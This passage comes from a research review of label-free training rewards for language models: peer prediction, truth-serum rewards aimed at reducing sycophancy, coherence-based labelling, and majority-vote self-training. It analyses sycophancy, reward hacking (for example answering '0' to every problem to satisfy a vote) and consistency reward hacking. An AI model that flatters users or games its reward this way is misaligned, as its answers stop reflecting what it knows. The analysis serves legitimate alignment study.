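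Qiu and colleagues conclude that peer prediction is robust to optimisation pressure, but their experiment applied very little. The pairs of answers were fixed before training began, so the model never got a score for a new answer and couldn't discover which phrases raised the score. Training on fixed pairs can only reward tricks that some participant happened to use in the collected answers.

A stronger test would score the trained model's new answers, train on those scores, and repeat this many times while checking accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that long training on majority votes ended in a sudden collapse, which a short run could miss. Repeated scoring would also take more compute. Scoring all 37,000 questions once takes 20 to 80 hours of GPU time with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, though using a 135-million-parameter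 expert should take much less.

### Learning from a combined answer

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, collect new answers as training proceeds. They train Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, three small models from different companies. The models answer each mathematics question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers before writing its own. The method treats the last answer as the group's combined answer and uses it where other methods would use a known correct answer. Training makes five passes through the questions, with a new random order of models for each pass.

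Each of the earlier models then gets a score for how well its answer predicts the combined one:

r = ln P(combined answer | question, model's own answer) − ln P(combined answer | question)

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information, and it has the same form as the source's score in peer prediction. However, the target is always the combined answer, and there is no separate expert. Each model supplies the probabilities for its own score, so the scoring changes as the model changes.

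Training makes the model more likely to repeat its own answer, but the effect is smaller when the answer has a higher r, meaning that it better predicts the combined answer. The method multiplies each training update by a weight of 1/(1 + e^(r/3)), which is 0.73 when r is −3, 0.5 when r is 0, and 0.27 when r is 3.

Feng and colleagues' formula doesn't correct a model that disagrees with the group, although they explain that such a model needs more correction and one that already agrees should change little. Suppose a model answers 3 on the rolling-circle puzzle and the combined answer is 4. If the 3 is a poor predictor of the combined answer, it gets a large weight. Because the combined answer affects only the size of the change, training then makes the model more likely to say 3 again.

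Only the model that answers last trains on the combined answer, because it wrote that answer. With three models and five passes, each model is last in 1.7 passes on average and has a 13% chance of never being last.

Accuracy rose anyway. The table gives averages calculated from the three models' individual results. One comparison method trained each model on its own answers. Another sampled several answers, took a majority vote on the final number, and trained the model on one answer that gave the winning number.

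| Benchmark | Before training (%) | Trained on own answers (%) | Trained on majority answers (%) | Peer-Predictive Self-Training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq (simultaneous equations) | 15.6 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| MATH-500-Numeric (varied problems) | 26.0 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 64.5 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The gains were uneven. On MultiArith, Llama improved by 7.7 percentage points but Gemma by only 0.9, well below the 3-point standard deviation between runs of the same method. Larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, also improved. Two Llama models of different sizes both improved when they trained together, which is some evidence that the method does more than teach weak models to copy strong ones.

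These results make it unlikely that the gains come only from extra training on a model's own answers or on majority answers. They don't show that the prediction score is responsible, because Peer-Predictive Self-Training also lets models read one another's work before answering and sometimes trains them on a combined answer. A direct test would keep both features and give every answer the same weight. This test would be especially useful because the formula gives the largest weights to the answers that predict the group worst.

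Feng and colleagues also point out that the best single model after training, Qwen, beat a majority vote of the three original models by 33.8% to 25.8% on MATH-500-Numeric. This is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen had already scored 32.6% before training and beat the original majority vote on all three benchmarks.

#### What the convergence theorem assumes

Feng and colleagues also prove that their method converges under a simplified description of training. Each model has an ability s and the combined signal has a quality v, both between 0 and 1. A model improves whenever v is higher than s, and v improves at a rate proportional to (1 − v) times the best model's ability.

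Neither quantity can fall. The equations imply that v rises to 1 if any model starts with some ability, and that every model eventually reaches perfect accuracy. In the experiments, however, progress slowed after a few passes, at an average of 19% on SimulEq. The equations have no term for mistakes that the models share, so they assume that the combined answer is a good guide and can't be used as evidence that it is.

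The researchers also trained the models on the benchmark questions, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on those same questions. They list tests on new questions as future work. Without those tests, it is unclear whether the models got better at mathematics or only settled on better answers to these questions.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum as a reward to try to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user against its own better judgement. For instance, a model may say a claim is false when asked neutrally, but call it true when a user insists that it is.

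The crowd is 64 responses from one model to one prompt. Each response contains a true/false answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would answer "true". Its reward is the sum of the information score and the prediction score. The information score rewards an answer that is more common than the crowd forecast, and the prediction score rewards an accurate forecast. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reinforces responses whose reward is above the crowd's average.

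This reward can favour either answer, depending on the forecasts. Suppose a user insists that a false claim is true, and 60% of the responses agree. If every forecast for "true" is 20%, that answer is more common than predicted, and the information score is ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 for "true" and ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 for "false". If every forecast is 80% instead, the scores are −0.29 for "true" and 0.69 for "false", so the reward favours the honest answer. The prediction score is meant to make the forecasts accurate. If they are all exactly 60%, both information scores are zero on this question, and any advantage for honesty must come from averaging over many questions.

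#### Assumptions about the model

The theory treats each response as coming from a rational participant that maximises its own score. Each participant has a private signal, drawn independently from the model's honest belief about the question, and all of them share a prior about what that belief might be. A shared prior is more plausible here than in a pool of models from different companies, because one model writes all the responses to the same prompt. But if the model's belief is wrong, the error affects all 64 signals.

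Different signals must also lead to different expectations about the rest of the group. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that they do, because the model is uncertain and its reasoning can reach different conclusions, so one answer is evidence about the others.

Finally, they assume that sycophancy affects only the answer. With some probability, a response repeats the user's opinion regardless of its private signal. Some transcripts support this assumption, because the reasoning reaches one conclusion and the last line gives the opposite answer. However, the assumption fails if the user's opinion also changes the reasoning. In that case the user has persuaded the model, so its private signal already agrees with the user and reporting that signal counts as honest.

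#### What the theorems say

According to the first theorem, each response scores best by honestly forecasting the group's answers, including those that repeat the user's opinion. The second theorem assumes that all responses make such forecasts and shows that, in a large enough group, a response's expected score is strictly lower if it follows the user than if it reports its own signal. This holds whether the other responses are all honest or partly sycophantic.

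By the third theorem, the group cannot raise its information score by agreeing on a rule other than honesty for turning signals into answers. Reversing every answer still scores as well as honesty. Mytsyk and colleagues think training is unlikely to end there, because a chat model starts out near honesty and any mixture of honest and reversed answers scores worse than either alone. If all 64 responses confidently give the same answer, they all score zero, so the update doesn't favour any of them and training can get stuck in that state.

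The second theorem ranks average rewards, and Mytsyk and colleagues state that they have not proved that training reduces sycophancy. They expect the reward to favour sycophancy at first, while the forecasts are still inaccurate. Sycophancy did rise temporarily in four of the five runs that used a version of the truth serum, but each version was run only once, so this could be chance.

#### The results

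The main experiment used SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 1,000 true/false questions on subjects such as science, world capitals and common myths. ChatGPT drafted the questions and the researchers checked them. They trained the model on 800, always with a user's opinion in the prompt, and kept 100 for the final test. They asked each test question with and without a user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed.

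After training, the share of changed answers fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the opinion fell by 2 points, or two questions. The next table compares this reward with others, in percentage points. All the results come from an ordinary prompt that doesn't ask for a forecast.

| Reward | Change in share of answers that flipped | Change in accuracy under pressure |
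|---|---|---|
| Information and prediction scores | −19.0 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Matching the correct answer | −18.0 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 | −13 |
| Randomised Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +0.2 | −5 |

Training on the information score alone failed, which fits the theory. Nothing kept the forecasts accurate, so the model collapsed onto a single answer under the training prompt. Training on the prediction score alone succeeded even though that score does not reward the true/false answer, so this result does not fit the theory.

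Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. The first is that they tell the model in the training prompt that it will be rewarded for a surprisingly common answer, which might discourage simple agreement. The second is that responses giving the group's majority answer may also contain better forecasts, so rewarding the forecasts would reinforce the majority answer by accident. If the second explanation is right, some of the benefit comes from a form of majority voting.

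The last three rows also fit the theory poorly. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum made sycophancy worse, even though it makes honesty an equilibrium in any group of at least three, whereas the original version guarantees this only for large groups. Peer Truth Serum has the weakest guarantee and requires no forecast. It rewards a response for matching a peer, and the reward is larger if the answer has been rare among the model's earlier responses to that question.

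Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers reduces sycophancy. They acknowledge that noise could also explain the difference, because the robust versions score each response against only two others instead of all 64. Whatever the cause, the strength of a mechanism's guarantee did not predict how well it worked as a reward.

The prompt requests a forecast of how many people would answer "true", but the reward compares that forecast with the model's own 64 responses. On a common myth, a model may forecast that most people will answer "true" while most of its own responses are "false". The correct answer is then more common than forecast and gets a high score, much as 4 does on the rolling-circle puzzle. But the prediction score pushes the forecast towards the model's own responses, so this advantage should shrink as training continues. The researchers did not check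 how closely the forecasts matched either people's answers or the model's responses.

The main result did not carry over well to other models. With the ordinary prompt, the share of changed answers rose by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. It fell by 9 points for Phi-3, but only after the researchers overrode their usual rule for choosing which version of the model to keep. The rule had picked a version that had collapsed and so gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion, and the researchers used the correct answers to choose a better one.

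When the user kept objecting for five turns, all five models held their position for longer, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of them. However, a model could do well in two of the three types of conversation by never changing its answer, which makes this result less reassuring.

Mytsyk and colleagues write that their results "say nothing about correctness", and that the reward would preserve an error if the model's belief were wrong. The accuracy gains came from a model that already knew most of the answers but had been abandoning them under pressure. Like the repair of the deceptive Llama model, these gains show that a peer score can help a model report more of what it knows.

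### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement among answers to different questions rather than among several answers to the same question. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model with no chat training to find labels, such as "true" or "false", for a set of claims. They then fine-tune the same model on those labels.

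A good set of labels should be mutually predictable. To measure this, the method hides one label, shows the model the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms. It also subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

score = α × Σ ln P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

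The weight α starts at 50, and the researchers sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search. They check only for simple contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. Penalising these contradictions stops the method from giving every claim the same label, which would make each label easy to predict from the others.

For example, a model could label as true the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and label the reverse of each as false. Swapping all four labels would be equally consistent, but the model assigns that labelling a lower probability because it has learned what "true" and "harmless" usually mean. The pretrained model thus supplies information that peer prediction lacks when everyone lies.

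#### How the search works

Trying every combination of labels is impossible for thousands of claims, so the method searches for a good set step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
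4. Accept the result if the total score has risen. If it has fallen by d, accept it anyway with probability e^(−d/T).
5. Lower T gradually and repeat.

Accepting some bad steps helps the search escape a poor early set of labels. When T is 10, the search accepts a 5-point fall 61% of the time. After several thousand steps, T is about 1 and the chance is 0.7%. The search needs two to four steps per claim on average. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately, because later steps corrected those labels.

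#### Accuracy and its limits

The researchers compared models fine-tuned on ICM's labels with models fine-tuned on labels from other sources. The tasks were to spot false claims based on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), check solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Alpaca has human ratings, and the other three tasks have answer keys.

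| Task | Trained on answer key or human labels (%) | Trained on GPT-4o's labels (%) | Trained on ICM's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (answer key) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K | 78.1 (answer key) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human labels) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 (answer key) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Of the results in these studies, the one on TruthfulQA comes closest to a test with distinguishing questions, because popular belief and the truth often differ on this benchmark. The labels mostly followed the truth, but this required a capable model with 70 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model did moderately worse with ICM than with the answer key.

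However, the test checks whether a model can distinguish truth from popular misconceptions, not from what other models would say. Articles correcting such misconceptions are also common, so a model can learn the corrections from its training text. It may even have seen the benchmark. Wen and colleagues could not check whether the Llama models they used had seen it, but they consider this less of a concern because those models scored only about 60% on the task without the method.

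*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why the method works. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-training as ways to make a model's behaviour more coherent, meaning more probable as a whole. Choosing the most coherent set of labels then amounts to choosing the simplest one, with simplicity measured by the pretrained model. The paper calls the full process semi-supervised because the pretrained model learned from a vast amount of human writing, even though ICM uses no human labels for the task.

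ICM can find only concepts that the pretrained model already treats as natural. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about the preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. No method could have worked out this preference from unlabelled poems, but the failure does show that coherent labels need not be the ones the developers want.

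A more worrying possibility for truthfulness is that the model recognises some other feature more easily than truth. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier unsupervised methods often failed because other prominent features also gave logically consistent labels, and they say that mutual predictability addresses this problem. It should help against features that the model finds hard to predict, but it could make the problem worse if the other feature is very predictable.

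Suppose 100 claims come with the opinion of a named professor, who endorses exactly one answer to each question. The labels could follow either the truth or the professor. If the model gives each truthful label a probability of 90%, the total log probability is 100 × ln 0.90 = −10.5. If it gives each label that follows the professor a probability of 99%, the total is −1.0. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, so ICM would give the professor's labels the higher score.

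A stress test could add a professor's opinion to questions with known answers and vary how often the professor is wrong. It could also replace the professor's opinion with the majority answer of several language models. If ICM's labels then followed the majority answer even when that answer was wrong, fine-tuning on them would teach the model to predict its peers' answers.

### Did any method improve on human labels?

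Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with judge models but not with training on correct answers. Feng and colleagues did compare their method with training on labels, using 500 solved problems from a separate mathematics collection. Training on labels produced smaller or less consistent gains. But only their own method was trained on the unlabelled test questions, so the comparison doesn't show that peer scores are more useful than labels for the same questions.

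The sycophancy experiment is a fairer comparison because every method trained on the same 800 questions. Fine-tuning on correct answers, with invented user opinions added to the prompts, reduced the share of changed answers to 1%, compared with 4% for the truth serum. It also raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points, compared with 13 for the truth serum, and used about one eightieth of the computation. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 17 points. Each method was run only once and tested on 100 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the comparison gives no reason to prefer the truth serum when labels are available.

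ICM beat human labels on Alpaca, by 68.0% to 65.5%. Only one person labelled each training pair, while the test used the majority view of four. ICM was therefore better than individual raters' labels for teaching a model to predict what a group of people would prefer. That is useful, but the raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness, so their majority view does not measure truth.

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on Anthropic's own high-quality human labels. The two assistants scored equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from a third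 reward model, the one used for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how highly that model rated the responses, not whether the responses were true.

The reward models differed more. With 5,000 pairs each, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult sets of questions it was right 66% of the time, while most of the others were close to chance. ICM did better only when human labels were scarce, for example when it used 5,000 unlabelled pairs and the human-label model used 512 labelled ones. This suggests that good human labels can still give a model information it lacks.

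The blog posts are the strongest case for going beyond human labels. Five people judged which of two posts a man had written, and were right about 60% of the time on the test questions. ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, almost as high as the accuracy from training on the bloggers' own reports of their gender. The model had picked up patterns in writing that people could not reliably use, and ICM brought them out without using the correct answers.

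This result is evidence that a model can give more accurate answers than its human raters could have taught it. However, the task was a choice between two options, and people were mostly unsure of the answer and had no popular wrong answer to mislead them or the model. The result also came from one model's labels for different questions rather than from several models predicting one another. The best training result for the peer-prediction score itself is still the recovery of accuracy that the researchers had deliberately removed.

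## Training on majority votes and other agreement rewards

A consensus reward is much simpler than peer prediction, and researchers have tried it far more often. It only needs a way to count matching answers, with no expert or forecasts. It usually doesn't need a second model either, because the votes can be one model's repeated answers to the same question.

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. It trains a model on the test questions themselves, without the answer key. Each round has five steps:

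1. Sample several answers to each question from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each response and count how often each one appears.
3. Treat the most common answer as a pseudo-label, meaning that it stands in for the correct one.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every response that ends in this answer and 0 to the rest.
5. Make responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so, then start again with the updated model.

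Other researchers use the same reward on ordinary training questions. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) sample 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics problems per round.

If a model gives the right answer in 60% of its attempts, we would expect ten attempts to produce six right answers, which earn 1 each, and four wrong ones, which earn 0. The average reward is 0.6, so each right answer earns 0.4 more than average and each wrong one 0.6 less. Training therefore pushes the model towards the right answer, as training with an answer key would.

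Now suppose the model is right in only 30% of its attempts, makes the same mistake in 45%, and gives various other wrong answers in the rest. In 20 attempts, the mistake gets about nine votes and the right answer six. The average reward is 0.45, so the mistake scores 0.55 above average and the right answer 0.45 below. Training therefore discourages the right answer as strongly as it discourages the other wrong answers.

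If a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, the right answer will usually win the vote. Taking more samples helps only when the right answer is already the model's most likely one. On a question with two possible answers, a model with 60% accuracy gets the majority right about 79% of the time with 15 attempts and 95% with 65. At 40% accuracy, the majority is wrong at those same rates.

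### A majority that keeps growing

If each question were trained on separately, repeated voting would turn any lead into near-unanimity. Suppose each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by 1.5 and leaves the other answers in the same proportions to one another. After ten rounds, its odds are about 58 times higher, so a 60% majority grows to 98.9%, and a wrong answer that leads with 45% grows to 97.9%. Further rounds bring both arbitrarily close to 100%, and the calculation is the same whether the leading answer is true or false.

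In the second case, the right answer has fallen from 30% to 1.1%. It would now appear in only about one in six sets of 16 attempts, and no method of counting votes can select it when it doesn't appear. Once all the attempts give the same wrong answer, they all receive the same reward, so the question stops affecting training and the mistake remains.

A model that follows this path is rewarded for a mistake it already makes, which is reward misspecification. A model could also earn the reward without attempting the question. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note that answering "0" to every mathematics problem would satisfy a majority vote. This would be reward hacking, similar to always saying "yes" to a frozen expert in peer prediction. They give the example to illustrate the danger and don't present it as behaviour seen in their experiments.

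*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports early gains followed by a sudden collapse, which shows that long training runs can go wrong in practice. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, cite it as evidence that prolonged training on such rewards can lead to reward hacking. But the cited paper also includes successful runs. Wilson and colleagues read its charts as showing that voting achieved 55% to 100% of the gain from true labels in four settings.

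In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) recorded a milder version of the problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 competition problems and tracked the share of attempts that gave the majority answer. This share rose much faster when the reward came from votes than when it came from true labels. Accuracy levelled off once the share reached its limit, at around step 125, as expected if unanimous questions no longer contribute to training. They call this consistency reward hacking, meaning that the model learns to agree with itself whether or not it is right.

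They also compared final accuracy on three sets of problems. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Test | Before training (%) | Trained on votes (%) | Trained on true labels (%) | Share of the gain achieved by votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition) | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 | 26% |
| AMC (easier competition) | 33.1 | 52.3 | 82.6 | 39% |
| MATH-500 (varied problems) | 59.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 67% |

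Training on majority votes achieved a smaller share of the gain when the model started out weaker, which fits the simple calculation. However, these models were trained on the test questions, so the one trained with true labels could have memorised some of the answers. Its scores are an upper limit for the method and a poor guide to how much mathematics it learned.

Zuo and colleagues' own results look far better. Wilson and colleagues calculate from these results that TTRL achieved about 110% of the gain from true labels in two settings. But in those settings the voting model trained on the test questions while the model with true labels trained on other problems, which favours voting. A fair test of whether votes can replace labels would train both models on the same questions and test them on new ones.

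### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues ran such a test with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. In the first round, the majority answer was right on only about 34% of the training questions. After 20 rounds, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, with one attempt per problem, had still risen by 24 percentage points, compared with 26 in an otherwise identical run that used true labels.

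The researchers argue that the effect of training can't be analysed one question at a time, because each training step adds up contributions from many questions and changes one shared set of parameters. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, and the other questions caused the rest. The first batch had 76 questions on which the majority was wrong but some attempts were right. They estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

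Wrong votes therefore do serious harm only if their effects add up. Each question contributes a gradient, which is a direction in which to move the parameters. Gradients that share a direction add up in proportion to the number of questions. Unrelated ones partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of that number. Wilson and colleagues split the voting update into a part along the true-label update and a sideways part, whose relative size R satisfies

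R² = ε × (sₑ² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

B is the number of questions, and ε is the fraction whose majority answer is wrong. For a single question, sₑ is the typical size of the sideways error and s_g is the typical size of the true-label gradient. Between different questions, ρₑ is the average alignment of the errors and ρ_g is the average alignment of the true-label gradients, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction.

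Suppose half the majorities are wrong, errors and gradients are the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the value the researchers measured where the majority was right. If the votes don't change the update's component along the true-label update, the angle between the two updates is as follows.

| Alignment of the errors (ρₑ) | Angle with 256 questions | Angle with 2,560 questions |
|---|---|---|
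| 0 | 16° | 6° |
| 0.02 | 28° | 27° |

A larger batch almost eliminates unrelated errors, but does very little about errors with a common direction.

At the start of training, the errors' alignment was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, no higher than expected from a random reward. The researchers also estimated the direction of the average voting update for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for noise, the direction matched the true-label direction within the margin of error in every case.

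In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers changed the pattern of errors while keeping their number the same. They started with true labels and reversed the reward for a fraction of the responses, chosen either at random or by a rule that picked the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. They then measured the cosine between the resulting update and the update from true labels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With 20% of rewards reversed, the cosine was 1.01 for random errors (sampling noise can take the estimate above 1) and 0.29 for errors chosen by the rule. With about 30% reversed by the rule, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from the truth.

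Random errors in the reward shorten the expected update without changing its direction. If each reward is wrong with probability ε, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the true-label update, or 40% of its length when ε is 0.3. Majority voting did better than would be expected from the number of wrong majorities, because a wrong pseudo-label still gives the correct reward of 0 to any wrong answer that doesn't match it. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only 7.5% of the individual rewards were wrong.

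#### Where the explanation runs out

These measurements mostly cover questions on which some attempts were right and others wrong, as was the case for 164 of the 256 questions in the first batch. On the other 92, the reported figures imply that every attempt was wrong. True labels give no signal on these questions, but votes can still reward a mistake. Including them increased the sideways error from 43% to 75% of the size of the true-label update, although the noise-corrected direction barely changed. Developers who want help with questions beyond people's ability would presumably have many like these.

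Some of the shared direction may also have little to do with mathematics. At the start, a computer could extract a final answer from 67% of the responses. In the run with true labels, this rose to 84% by the eighth round. Both rewards give 0 to a response with no readable answer, so both teach the model to put its answer in the expected place. Wilson and colleagues don't separate this effect from the others.

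The pseudo-labels must also come from the current model. The researchers relabelled one batch with the original model's majority answers, which were almost as accurate as the current model's (33% versus 35%). The original model's labels delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for the current model's.

Finally, two runs can end in different places even when their individual steps point the same way. Over nine rounds, the errors from voting accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The reward also became a worse guide to accuracy in the voting run, where the gap between reward and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points. With true labels, the gap stayed at 9 or 10. This looks like an early stage of the self-agreement that Yang and colleagues described, but the runs lasted only 26 rounds, too few to show whether a collapse would have followed.

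Wilson and colleagues explain why voting can work for a while, and predict that it should fail when the same errors recur across many questions. They give widely shared misconceptions as an example.

### Repairing the vote

Several methods try to prevent training from reinforcing a wrong majority answer. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how stable each answer is. It first samples answers in the usual way, then makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy for one step to make its most confident choices less likely, and samples again from the copy. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean, 2pq/(p + q), of its shares p and q in the two sets of samples. This mean is high only if both shares are high.

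For example, suppose a wrong answer falls from 50% to 10% after the disturbance, while the right one falls only from 30% to 25%. Their scores are 0.17 and 0.27, so the right answer wins despite losing the original vote. But if the model has learned the mistake firmly, the wrong answer might fall only to 40% and the right one to 15%. The wrong answer then wins by 0.44 to 0.20. The method can correct a mistake that is easy to disturb, but it may well fail to correct a misconception that the model has learned from thousands of documents.

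Du and colleagues trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems without labels and tested them on eight benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Before training (%) | Majority vote (%) | Dual Consensus (%) | True labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

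The repair greatly improved results for Llama, for which ordinary voting had hardly worked, but added a point or less for the Qwen models.

SCRL, a method by Yan and colleagues, ignores weak majorities by rewarding the majority answer only if it meets strict conditions. A 70% threshold, for example, would have prevented the 45% mistake above from being rewarded. But it would also leave many correct answers to hard questions unrewarded, and would still reward any mistake that the model makes 90% of the time.

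TTRL-Guard, by Lin and colleagues, focuses on the stage when the right answer is disappearing. It monitors how stable the vote is during training and reduces the reward where the majority looks unreliable. This could preserve a right answer that still has some support. However, a vote can be stable because the model is right or because it has settled on a mistake, and the method has no outside information to distinguish the two.

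Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) compared both methods with their own, CANON, in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*. In CANON, a frozen copy of the model is given one solution that reached the majority answer. At each position in the model's other attempts, the copy assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The model learns to match those probabilities without being given the solution, so it gets guidance at every token instead of one reward per response.

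All the methods in the next table trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 83 AMC questions. The last column shows the average score across AMC and three tests whose questions the model had not trained on.

| Method | AMC (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.0 | 43.1 |
| TTRL | 70.3 | 45.8 |
| SCRL | 71.0 | 46.2 |
| TTRL-Guard | 70.5 | 46.1 |
| CANON | 76.5 | 49.4 |
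| True labels, 60 steps | 71.7 | 46.8 |
| True labels, 180 steps | 79.6 | 49.3 |

SCRL and TTRL-Guard improved on plain voting by less than one point on AMC, where one question is worth 1.2 points. CANON gained much more, in about a seventh of the computing time. But Gkountouras and colleagues found that CANON helped most on questions where the original majority answer was correct but had low confidence, and did harm where it was wrong with high confidence.

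Yang and colleagues penalise agreement directly by giving less weight to a question when the model's attempts produce few different answers. The penalty slows the drift towards unanimity but doesn't change which answer the model drifts towards. They also use the model's confidence to discard doubtful votes. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best version of the method raised the average over the three tests above from 51.6% to 53.8%, compared with 78.7% with true labels.

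Zhang and colleagues score the reasoning instead of counting final answers. After each step of an attempt, they measure the probability the model assigns to that attempt's final answer and to the rival answers from other attempts. They reward reasoning that makes its own answer the more probable one early and keeps it so. They found this pattern more often in correct solutions, and training on this reward raised Llama 3.2 3B to 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% from training on true labels.

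On a question with a trap, such as the rolling-circle puzzle, this reward could favour a model that misses the trap over one that corrects its mistake. If a model divides the circumferences and answers 3, its reasoning supports that answer throughout. If it starts with 3, then accounts for the curved track and changes its answer to 4, its reasoning appears inconsistent because the early steps pointed to 3.

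### Votes from other models

All these repairs rely on the model's own answers, confidence or sensitivity to disturbance. Votes from other models can add information the model lacks. *LLMs as a Jury*, cited earlier for evidence on selecting answers by agreement, also tests such votes in training.

The paper uses a simpler method than reinforcement learning. A model writes eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each problem, the researcher keeps up to two solutions that reach a target answer, and fine-tunes the model on them. The target is the model's own majority answer, the majority answer of three other models, or the true answer. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with one training run per result.

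| Model and source of the target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, true answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, other models | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, true answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

For the smaller model, training on other models' votes achieved most of the gain on MATH-500 that training on true answers did, and training on its own votes achieved much less. *LLMs as a Jury* again attributes the difference to less correlated errors. But the other models were larger than the one being trained, and two of them specialise in mathematics. Their votes may have helped because they were more accurate, whether or not their errors were less correlated.

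The larger model gained about as much on MATH-500 from its own votes. The paper suggests that this model's majority votes were already reliable. Another possibility is that the other models were no longer larger than the model being trained. Training with equally accurate peers would help separate the two explanations.

The differences are also small enough for chance to matter, since three points on MATH-500 is only 15 problems. On GSM8K, training on other models' votes improved the larger model by 4 points more than training on the true answers to the same questions, which is hard to explain except by noise or some accidental benefit of the selection.

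Developers of the most capable model would have no stronger model to consult, and peers that share its mistakes would add little information. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they rely less on independent evidence.

### New knowledge or more reliable answers?

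Training on majority votes can raise a model's score without adding to its knowledge. If the model already gives the right answer to a question more often than any other answer, say 60% of the time, training can raise its chance of being right in one attempt to nearly 100%. A single attempt then does about as well as a vote over many attempts did before. This kind of improvement can't exceed the accuracy of the original vote, so a more accurate vote after training is a sign that something else has changed.

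Wilson and colleagues measured both on MATH-500 after 20 rounds.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Trained on votes | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | +23.7 | +26.2 |
| Majority of 64 attempts | +2.6 | +9.9 |

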